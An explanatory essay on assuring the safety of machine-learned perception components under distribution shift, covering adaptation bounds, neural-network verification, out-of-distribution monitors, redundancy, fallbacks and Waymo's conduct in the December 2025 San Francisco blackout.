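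Accuracy on the weakest subgroup can be just as hard to predict. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined shifts in which the link between a record's source and its label changes, for example when most positive cases come from one hospital in training and from another in use. Across five runs with different seeds, a model's accuracy on its worst group before the shift did not reliably predict its accuracy on its worst group afterwards.

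### The adaptation bound

Mathematicians have worked out which assumptions would be enough for a test result to hold in new conditions. The best-known example is a theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). It concerns a source domain, where developers have labelled data, and a target domain, where they want to use the model. Each domain consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule that gives the right answers. For the warehouse vehicle, the source could be the aisles and the target an outdoor yard.

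For any model h in a class H of possible models, such as all the versions of a network that different weights would produce, the theorem states:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term on the left, ε_T(h), is the target error, the share of target inputs that h gets wrong. The source error, ε_S(h), is the same share of source-domain inputs, and an ordinary test estimates it.

The divergence, d(S, T), compares how often two models in H give different answers in the aisles with how often they do so in the yard. It is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair of models in H. If one pair disagrees on 2 percent of aisle images and 12 percent of yard images, and no pair has a larger gap, half the divergence is 10 percentage points.

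The joint error, λ, is the source error plus the target error of the single model in H for which that sum is lowest. If that model is wrong on 1 percent of aisle images and 2 percent of yard images, λ is 3 percent. If the approved detector has a source error of 1 percent, the bound on its yard error is 1 + 10 + 3 = 14 percent.

The bound comes from adding three inequalities. In the yard, the approved detector can be wrong only where the best joint model is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate there is at most the sum of those two rates. Their rate of disagreement in the yard is at most their rate in the aisles plus half the divergence. In the aisles, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their error rates there.

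Developers can estimate the divergence without labels, because they don't need the right answers to see whether two models disagree. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier separates them, the larger the estimated divergence.

The joint error, λ, is different because it includes the best joint model's error in the yard, which nobody can count without knowing the right answers there. Suppose a component looks for people with a crude heat sensor, and 10 percent of its readings show a warm patch at body temperature. Every such patch is a person at the first site and a heated pipe at the second. The readings have the same distribution at both sites, so the divergence is zero. But whatever a model answers for a warm patch will be wrong at one of the sites, so λ is at least 10 percent. Unlabelled readings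 would give no sign of this. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that even zero divergence may not be enough.

The bound is also too loose to justify approving the vehicle for the yard. Daylight makes yard images easy to tell apart from aisle images, so a flexible class of networks probably contains a pair that disagrees on almost every aisle image and agrees on almost every yard image. Half the divergence is then close to 100 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate in the yard is at most about 100 percent. A smaller class of models would reduce the divergence, but it might contain no model that works well in both places, which would raise λ.

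Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term to the bound. This term grows with the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 10, a million unlabelled images from each place and 95 percent confidence, the term is about 7 percentage points.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are relative to the best joint model. An absolute bound would require strong assumptions about how the source and target are related. A large bound does not predict failure, since the detector could still miss only 1 percent of people in the yard.

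The same theory shows how much a few labelled yard images help. Suppose developers calculate a combined error that weights yard errors by α and aisle errors by 1 − α. The combined error differs from the true yard error by at most (1 − α) times the sum of half the divergence and λ. In the example that sum is 13 points, so with α = 0.9 the difference is at most 1.3 points. However, a small set of labelled yard images gives an imprecise estimate of the yard error, and the heavy weight passes this imprecision on to the combined error.

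### Accuracy on a line

Real shifts are often more regular than the theory requires. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they plotted every model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. They used a probit scale, which stretches both ends of the range so that a rise from 98 to 99 percent covers much more distance than a rise from 50 to 51.

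The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, the line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on later years and scored on their worst region, it accounted for 98.4 percent. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

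The line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy, so models lose accuracy in the new conditions in a predictable way. A detector that is 97.7 percent accurate in the aisles has a value of 2 on the probit scale. If the line for the yard multiplies this value by 0.9 and subtracts 0.5, the predicted value in the yard is 1.3, or 90.3 percent accuracy.

However, the developers need labelled images from the yard to find the numbers 0.9 and 0.5, and with those images they can test the detector there directly. A line fitted in one yard could help them predict accuracy in another only if the same line fits both yards, which is another assumption about untested conditions.

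Miller and colleagues also found a clear exception in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where a model has to decide whether each image contains a tumour. Among models that were 95 percent accurate at the original hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong image augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the link between accuracy at the original hospitals and accuracy at the new one.

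*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer, can cause models that are more accurate before a shift to be less accurate after it. The paper proved the conditions for a large error after a shift only for a linear classifier.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examined whether the upward lines were partly a product of the tests. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they audited leading datasets and found that most still showed the line. They attribute this to the datasets rarely changing the shortcuts that models rely on, which makes them like a second warehouse with the same vest rule. The paper derives conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, and the line disappears under those conditions.

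Averaging can also make the relationship between models' accuracy before and after a shift look linear. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, took about 1,800 models trained on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 images in the fifth collection, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and on the new one was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the new images with the lowest possible correlation. On a subset of 55,000 images, most of the collection, it was −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse on that subset.

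A search for bad subsets will always find something, so the controls matter. The researchers evaluated the chosen subset with models that had not been used to choose it. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was weakly positive in subsets of the images misclassified most often, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. But both stages used the same images, so the experiment is better evidence about new models than about new patients. The subset also would not have been easy to identify in advance. A category of abnormalities of the lung lining was only slightly more common in it than in the whole collection (68 percent compared with 61). Such subsets also varied greatly in size. In a test that moved from photographs and paintings to sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6 percent of the images.

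*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives an example of an average that conceals a reversal in ranking. An ordinary text classifier had learned to use a cue involving actors. It was 87.0 percent accurate when the cue pointed to the right label, 75.9 percent without the cue and 57.4 percent when the cue pointed to the wrong label. Another training method, which discourages reliance on links that change between datasets, produced accuracies of 72.6, 71.6 and 67.1 percent. With the three conditions weighted equally, the ordinary classifier has the higher average, 73.4 percent against 70.4, but it is 9.7 points less accurate when the cue points to the wrong label, the condition that would matter most in a safety test.

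A more accurate model usually does better on a shifted dataset as a whole, but it may not do better on large groups within that dataset, especially if a shortcut it relied on stops working. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this claim, which is narrower than the one the original plots suggested.

### Checking the assumption in advance

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled images from a new site, and some methods try to use these to estimate accuracy there. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when the accuracies of many models follow a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree also follow a line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate accuracy at the new site.

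The estimate depends on the agreement line staying close to the accuracy line. If two detectors both mistake a worker's silver suit for packaging, they agree but both miss the worker. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting accuracy after a shift and found that they fail on subgroups with a strong misleading correlation, though their estimates still ranked models fairly well on subgroups without one. The methods are therefore least reliable when models rely on the shortcuts that most worry a safety assessor.

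Existing data can sometimes test the assumption. If the new conditions are a different mix of old ones, developers can change the proportions in their labelled data and measure the result. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* found that worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the strength of this kind of shift, so testing a few strengths may be enough to estimate the others. Developers can also train on all warehouses but one, test on that one, and repeat this for each warehouse. Success at many left-out warehouses makes success at a similar new one more plausible.

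But a site where people wear silver suits may not be similar to the warehouses in the data. Leaving out warehouses tests the assumption that sites differ in familiar ways, but rearranging the data cannot add a garment that appears in none of them. Existing data can therefore help confirm the assumption for new mixtures and similar sites, but not for a condition that affects the detector in a new way.

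### What formal verification proves

In formal verification, engineers write a property as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a program tries to prove that every input meeting the first condition gives an output meeting the second. If the property is false, the program may find a counterexample. A proof covers every input in the stated range rather than a sample of them, including inputs far from any training example.

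*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this to 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in the speeds and courses of two aircraft and advise whether to turn. The properties to be proved included that a network will always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and will never do so if it is close enough and on a collision course. Several such properties were proved.

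They could do so because a ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a tiny network that calculates ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the result is x. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so the result is also x. Checking these two cases therefore proves that the output equals the input for infinitely many inputs.

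Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there can be up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, so it can often leave many ReLUs unsplit. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every instance of it.

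It would be useful to verify that the warehouse vehicle's stopping-distance component never predicts a distance shorter than the true one at any speed up to 4 metres a second. A verifier could return 4 metres a second as a counterexample, even though the highest speed in the training data is 2 metres a second. The engineers would have to supply the formula for the true distance, which would put this added assumption in the specification, where an assessor can examine it.

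No such formula exists for the person detector. The property to be proved would have to begin "for every image that contains a person", and nobody can write that condition in terms of pixel values. If engineers could, they could use the condition itself as the detector and would not need to train a network.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one photograph that the network classifies correctly, allow every pixel to change by a small amount, such as two of 256 brightness levels, and prove that no combination of these changes alters the answer. This covers an enormous number of images, but nearly all of them look the same to a person. A worker who takes one step sideways, or puts on a silver suit, changes many pixels by far more than the proof allows. Proving robustness around 10,000 test photographs would still not cover any photograph that differs from all of them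 by more than the allowed amount.

The networks in verification research have become much larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 13 ranked tools and problems that range from ACAS Xu to vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits for a set of related problems can total at most six hours. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, entered every category.

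Such tools calculate upper and lower limits for the values inside a network, layer by layer. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the next unit doubles it, the unit's value lies between 0.8 and 1.2. When the limits on the final scores are too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller ones and repeats the calculation for each. Limits tend to widen from layer to layer, and splitting takes time, so a large network is much easier to verify when only small changes to the input are allowed. Bensalem and colleagues describe the same trade-off, with methods restricted in either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that can vary.

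The number of weights in a network is a poor measure of what researchers can verify about it. They can prove broad safety properties for networks with a few meaningful inputs and hundreds of ReLUs. For image classifiers with millions of weights, they try to verify narrow properties around individual images. A problem's inclusion in the contest doesn't mean that any tool solved it, and Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem.

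Even a correct proof may assume slightly different arithmetic from what the vehicle uses. Many tools use exact real numbers, while processors round, and two processors may round differently. The organisers of the 2026 contest tightened their rules because an earlier rounding tolerance could have allowed a proof and a counterexample to the same property both to count as correct. A result very close to the limit can change with the software or processor that runs the network. An assessor should therefore ask whether the proof allows for rounding on the hardware in the validated version.

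### The case for pretraining and physical knowledge

Developers can reasonably reply that they can build a modern detector on a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of varied pictures, which probably include protective suits, foil and cold stores. The pretraining data would then cover much of what one warehouse's images leave out. Engineers also routinely extrapolate from physical laws, and nobody tests a bridge under every possible combination of loads.

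Pretraining is often useful, but the evidence on how far it extends reliable behaviour is mixed. Miller and colleagues compared models' ordinary accuracy with their accuracy after a shift in the data. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, the relationship between the two was different for models pretrained on ImageNet than for other models. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, the relationship was the same for both groups, so pretrained models were no more accurate after the shift than their ordinary accuracy would predict. D'Amour and colleagues found that image models pretrained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, still varied on stress tests. *OODBench* (2026) found that nine large models that handle both images and text performed consistently worse on its out-of-distribution images.

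Other work is better at comparing pretrained models than at guaranteeing that any of them is safe. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) examined 116 foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. In 92 percent of 454 comparisons between models of the same type, a statistic chosen for that type correctly identified the model that lost less accuracy after a shift. That would help a developer choose a starting point, but both models could still be unsafe, for example if one lost 30 percentage points of accuracy and the other lost 40.

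A better average also does not bound the miss rate for any particular garment, because it can hide a weak subgroup. If pretraining cuts the average miss rate over 50 unfamiliar garments from 20 percent to 4, the new detector might still miss everyone wearing two of them. If the silver suit is one of those two, the improvement does not help the person wearing it. Most developers cannot inspect everything in a pretraining collection, so they may be unable to tell whether it contained such a suit.

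Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, says the field tends to assume that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the robustness of foundation models as a problem closer to monitoring a changing system than to certifying a fixed classifier. That seems right for a detector when nobody can list all the conditions it will be used in. Pretraining is a good reason to expect fewer failures and to prefer one model over another, but the developers still have to test the detector on the silver suit or keep the vehicle away from people who wear it.

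Physical knowledge justifies extrapolation more strongly because its support comes from outside the dataset. The formula v²/(2a) for stopping distance from speed v rests on mechanics and on measurements of many other vehicles. An engineer who knows the deceleration a can use the formula beyond the speeds in the training data, provided that a stays the same. If the brakes fade with heat, a falls and the formula underestimates the stopping distance.

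Knowing the right equations may not be enough if the data don't determine their constants. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to the early stage of an outbreak that followed the model's equations exactly, and the forecasts of the peak still differed by orders of magnitude. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Transmission and recovery rates of 0.3 and 0.1 a day therefore give the same early growth as rates of 1.2 and 1.0, but about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5 percent in the second. Early case counts alone cannot distinguish the two cases, although directly measuring how long people stay infectious could.

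Physical knowledge covers only part of a person detector's task. Optics can predict how a lamp's brightness affects an image, and a limit on walking speed can rule out a worker crossing ten metres of aisle between two frames. Neither implies that the network will give a worker in a silver suit a score above 0.5.

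## Monitors and fallbacks around the component

Engineers may not need to predict the detector's score for a worker in a silver suit if another part of the vehicle catches the miss. They have long protected people from unreliable parts this way. For example, a boiler's relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, so nobody has to prove that the thermostat never fails. For a learned component, the protection consists of a monitor, which checks the component's inputs or outputs and raises an alarm, and a fallback, which is what the system does when it can't rely on the component.

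Suppose the detector misses 100 of 10,000 people. If a monitor flags 95 of those misses and the vehicle then stops safely in 94 cases, only six people remain in danger, without any improvement to the detector. This reduction depends on the monitor flagging most failures, including those in conditions that defeat the detector, and on the vehicle having a safe response to the alarm.

### How out-of-distribution detectors score an input

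An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using ordinary data, for example so that 99 percent of ordinary images raise no alarm.

The easiest score to obtain is the network's own confidence. If the warehouse detector gives an image region a person score of 0.02, its confidence that the region contains nobody is 98 percent. At a score of 0.45, that confidence is only 55 percent, so a confidence monitor would raise an alarm.

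Feature distance uses the list of numbers that the network computes just before its answer. Developers average these lists for each class in the training data, then measure how far a new image's list is from the nearest average, often using Mahalanobis distance.

To compute a density score, developers train a separate model to estimate how probable an image is among the training images, and treat improbable images as unfamiliar. They can also train several copies of the detector from different random starting weights and look for disagreement. If five copies score a region 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, the monitor raises an alarm. If all five score it 0.02, the monitor raises no alarm, even if the region contains a silver suit that all five missed.

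### Unfamiliar inputs with ordinary scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring formulas will not solve this problem. Confidence measures how sure a network is about which known label to assign, and feature distance measures whether the network's internal values for an input are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from somewhere other than the training data. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks isn't trained to distinguish either from a dog, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck.

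In one experiment, a network was trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and was then tested on photographs of dogs. The features it computed for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. Feature distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues also tested how much a better distance measure could reduce this failure. For networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to the internal representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that no real monitor would have. It still could not fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets. Even with the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, it fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier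 might do better.

Confidence-based scores did no better. Across 14 networks, they accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of ordinary ones. They also raised false alarms on ordinary images, because many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and have more than one correct label, which lowers the networks' confidence. The scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6.

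That last result matters less for a safety monitor than for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. A worker half hidden by a pallet may get a person score of 0.45 even though the image is not out of distribution, and the vehicle should still slow down. Confident misses are more serious. They occur whenever an unfamiliar input shares the features that the network uses to recognise something harmless.

Density scores have a different weakness, which is that a better model of the training data can be a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar values rates −2 and +2 as equally unusual, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. It ranks a random unfamiliar value as more unusual than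 a random familiar one about 85.5 percent of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, rates larger values as more unusual and ranks such pairs correctly about 92.1 percent of the time. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with the internal numbers of an ImageNet network, where making the density model cruder steadily improved detection.

Their argument against monitoring disagreement between copies of a model is less convincing. They point out that uncertainty about a model's weights shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, so a monitor based on that uncertainty should get worse with more data. But they showed this only for a single layer trained on fixed features, and data constrain that layer's weights far more than those of a whole network. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds diverged on altered images, so disagreement between copies can carry some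 information about unfamiliar inputs.

Developers can also train a network on examples of unfamiliar things. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the "other" class, but not hamsters and mice. In the warehouse, pictures of foil blankets might help a monitor flag someone in a silver suit but would probably do little to help it flag someone in a mascot costume. A related method trains the network to give low confidence scores to a large set of outside images. In Li and colleagues' test, this reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images of familiar objects, which a good detector should handle.

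### When detection is possible in principle

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. It proves that even when no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar, no algorithm succeeds in every such case, however many examples it gets, because unfamiliar inputs can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones.

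An algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they all lie more than a known distance τ from the familiar ones. It accepts only inputs within τ of a training example, so it never accepts an unfamiliar one. As training examples accumulate, the accepted region covers more of the familiar inputs, and false alarms fall towards zero. We can't know in advance how many examples this takes unless the range of familiar inputs has a known limit. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection can be learned in some cases without a gap, for example when the probability of familiar inputs varies smoothly across the input space.

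Even when the range is known, covering it can take a very large number of examples. If light levels run from 100 to 500 lux and τ is 50 lux, about eight well-spaced examples are enough. Covering ten independent measurements with the same spacing would take roughly 8^10 examples, or about a billion.

Garov and Chaudhuri say that detectors work reasonably well in practice, and suggest that real data and the usual benchmarks may have convenient properties such as a gap. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' poor results, many of which came from unfamiliar images that the networks represented much like familiar ones. For the warehouse, the theorem replaces the unproven assumption that the detector finds people in silver suits with another unproven assumption, that silver suits lie more than τ from everything in the training data. Developers cannot check this for garments they have never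 seen.

### Rare inputs and frequent alarms

Even a monitor that works well can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar frames are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95 percent of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of familiar ones. In a million frames, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

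At twenty frames a second, a million frames last just under 14 hours, so the vehicle would get a false alarm every five seconds. To limit false stops to one per eight-hour shift, the developers would need a false-alarm rate below about two in a million frames, and with a threshold that strict, the monitor would miss more unfamiliar frames. A monitor with the average performance that Li and colleagues measured for confidence scores would do worse than the one assumed here, catching fewer than 40 of the 100 unfamiliar frames and raising about 50,000 false alarms.

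Waiting for several alarms in a row helps only to the extent that false alarms are independent. If each frame had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, three in a row would happen about once in a million frames. But a torn banner hanging in an aisle may trigger a false alarm in every frame while it is in view.

It is reasonable to use monitors even though they are imperfect. The National Academies acknowledge that novelty detection is never perfect but still want every learned component to have its own novelty detector. Without one, the vehicle would get no warning for any of the 100 unfamiliar frames. False alarms are tolerable if the response causes little disruption. The committee recommends hedging. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may allow its cameras to recognise the object, and should give a wide margin to any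 unfamiliar object that seems able to move. A warehouse vehicle that slows from 2 metres a second to 1 needs only a quarter of the distance to stop. Developers can also add the flagged images to the training data.

This defence supports fitting a monitor, but not putting the 95 percent into the safety case. Developers have to measure that figure on unfamiliar images they already have, and they will usually want to train the detector on those images. They can hold some back for testing, but according to the National Academies, the estimate is valid only if known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can test before the system enters service. If false alarms make the vehicle too slow for its work, a site manager also has a strong motive to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off.

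### Monitors of operating conditions

Other monitors check whether the surroundings are within the operational design domain, not whether an image is strange. A light meter can stop the warehouse vehicle below 100 lux, and a position sensor can stop it at the yard door. For their example of a freeway-only car, the National Academies suggest using satellite positioning to check the road and cameras to check light, fog and rain. A monitor that uses a learned component to recognise fog will sometimes be wrong itself. To train one, developers have to collect examples of all the ways the system could leave its domain.

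Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, developed such a monitor for a car that parks itself. They started from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, traced the events that could lead to it, and listed the measurable conditions behind each event. They then divided each condition into numerical bands. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst class of fog begins when visibility drops below 60 metres. While the car drives, a probabilistic model combines the measured conditions with evidence about the network and its data to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

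They also had a program refine the limits using simulated drives, and the published rules contain a contradiction that shows why somebody should read them. For the same lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rain is light. Under those conditions, a car doing 60 km/h in light rain is both inside and outside the domain. An engineer can find this contradiction in minutes, but could not if it lay in the weights of a neural network.

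Monitors of this kind are comparatively easy to test, because engineers can check whether a light meter reads 80 lux correctly. But every reading can be within its limits when the component faces an unusual input, such as a worker in a silver suit standing in a dry aisle at 400 lux.

### Checking a command and checking perception

A short hand-written program can sometimes guarantee a safety property by overriding a learned controller. Suppose a neural network chooses the warehouse vehicle's speed, and a laser scanner measures 1.5 metres to the nearest obstacle. The brakes act after half a second and then slow the vehicle at 1 metre per second squared. From speed v, the vehicle needs 0.5v + v²/2 metres to stop. This is less than 1.5 metres only for speeds below about 1.3 metres per second, so the program reduces any faster command to 1.3. The vehicle can then stop in time whatever speed the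 network outputs, provided the obstacle stands still, the scanner's reading is correct and the brakes work as specified. Engineers can verify the program completely without understanding the network.

The checker can rule out dangerous speeds by comparing the command with a result calculated from a formula and two measurements. It does not need the best speed or an explanation of the network's output. A perception output can't be checked this way because there is nothing similar to compare it with. When the person detector reports an empty aisle, a checker can confirm the report only by determining whether the aisle is empty, which is the detector's own task.

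A monitor can still check parts of a component's output. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) wrote a rule for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, requiring that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames while it stays there. A small monitoring program checked the rule as the simulated car drove. In 100 ordinary scenarios, it raised no false alarms. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In one, glare hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a tracked person had vanished.

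The detection rate of 93.5 percent was almost guaranteed to be high. Yang and Wang measured the detector's failures by whether its output broke the rule, and the monitor checked essentially the same rule. In the two failures the monitor missed, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian a statue. This works in a simulator, which stores the true identity of every object, but on a road a monitor would need a perfect pedestrian detector to apply the rule.

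The rule also applies only once the network has classified something as a pedestrian. A worker whose silver suit keeps the pedestrian score at 0.02 in every frame never triggers it. Consistency checks catch people whose detections flicker or disappear, but they miss people the network never detects.

Engineers can avoid this difficulty by using a monitor with a simpler task. A laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any object in its path doesn't have to recognise people, so it doesn't matter whether they are wearing a yellow vest or a silver suit. However, the vehicle will also stop for empty boxes and loose plastic wrap, and a scanner that sweeps one plane 20 centimetres above the floor will miss an arm reaching out from a shelf. Where these limitations are acceptable, the scanner performs the safety function, and the learned detector only makes the vehicle work more smoothly. The assessor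 then doesn't have to trust one network to monitor another.

### Two detectors with the same weaknesses

If no simple checker is available, developers may add another person detector and have the system brake when either one finds somebody. Suppose each detector misses 1 percent of people. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01 percent of cases, or 10 in 100,000. But if the second detector misses 30 percent of the people the first one misses, both fail in 0.3 percent of cases, or 300 in 100,000.

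Such a large overlap can arise between unconnected detectors if the same people are hard for both to detect. Suppose one person in 30 is hard to detect, because of posture or poor light, and each detector misses 30 percent of these people and nobody else. Each then misses 1 percent of people overall. If the detectors err independently on the hard cases, both miss the same 9 percent of them, or 0.3 percent of all people.

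Shared training data make the overlap worse. If both teams train on the month of footage in which everyone wears a vest, both networks can learn to rely on the vest to detect a person. Both will also learn to ignore half-hidden workers if they share labels from annotators who skipped them. Using different random seeds or network designs doesn't make up for clothing that is missing from all the images. Two detectors built on the same pretrained model can also inherit the same gap from it.

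A monitor that uses the detector's own internal numbers depends on the detector even more closely. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the overlap that led the classifier to mistake dogs for cats also kept the distance score from flagging them.

A different kind of sensor helps more, unless the same condition defeats it too. A thermal camera detects people by their heat, even in the dark and whatever colour they wear. But an insulated silver suit keeps heat in and reflects the cold walls, so the thermal camera could also miss the worker, for a reason unrelated to the first detector's training. Engineers therefore have to check which sensors would still work in each hazardous condition.

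Developers can measure the overlap with little extra work in conditions they have already tested. If the first detector missed 100 people, they run the second on those 100 and count how many it also misses. Thirty misses would rule out the optimistic figure of 0.01 percent. The count does not carry over to untested conditions, where both detectors might miss everyone. A second detector also adds its own false alarms. If each stops the vehicle needlessly once an hour, the pair will do so up to twice an hour.

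### Fallbacks when the system cannot stop

Yang and Wang distinguish three responses to an alarm. A fail-safe system moves to a state of minimal risk, such as a controlled stop. A fail-operational system switches to a backup that can continue the task, and a fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed.

An aircraft in flight cannot brake to a halt when a component fails. Regulators approve many twin-engine airliners for routes up to three hours' single-engine flight from the nearest suitable airport, so whatever replaces a failed component may have to work for hours. The usual fallback is a simpler controller that engineers can verify, which takes over from the learned one. This backup must cope with the situation it inherits. If it needs 500 feet of height to pull out of a dive, an alarm at 400 feet comes too late, however accurate it is. The monitor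 therefore has to act while the backup can still recover, which means relying on weaker evidence and raising more false alarms.

Some aircraft fallbacks can also be used only a limited number of times. Suppose a learned component finds the runway with a camera, and the pilots abandon the landing and climb away whenever a monitor reports an unfamiliar image. If they have fuel for thirty minutes and each circuit takes ten, they have three more attempts. If low cloud caused the first alarm, it will probably cause the next three. The pilots need either a way to land without seeing the runway, such as radio guidance, or enough fuel to reach an airport with clear skies.

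### The San Francisco blackout

Cars can stop as a fallback, but they may then depend on remote help to move again. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed and waits where it is for the answer, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

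Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they crossed dark signals without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Over the eleven hours, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, although some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that people had to retrieve a car in at least 63 instances. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count each stop as a separate car.

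The fallback failed because every car needed the same limited group of people at once. Recognising dark signals was not the main problem, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Suppose remote workers can answer 30 requests a minute and normally get 10. If an outage raises this to 40, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, a new request waits ten minutes behind 300 others. Each request may be sensible on its own, and the system would pass a test with one car at one dark signal. Waymo has declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders cannot work out the real capacity.

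Stopping protected the passengers and the people in front of the cars, but it endangered others. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car was in its way. Another car blocked a fire crew heading to an active fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its records were not designed to measure this and that it cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

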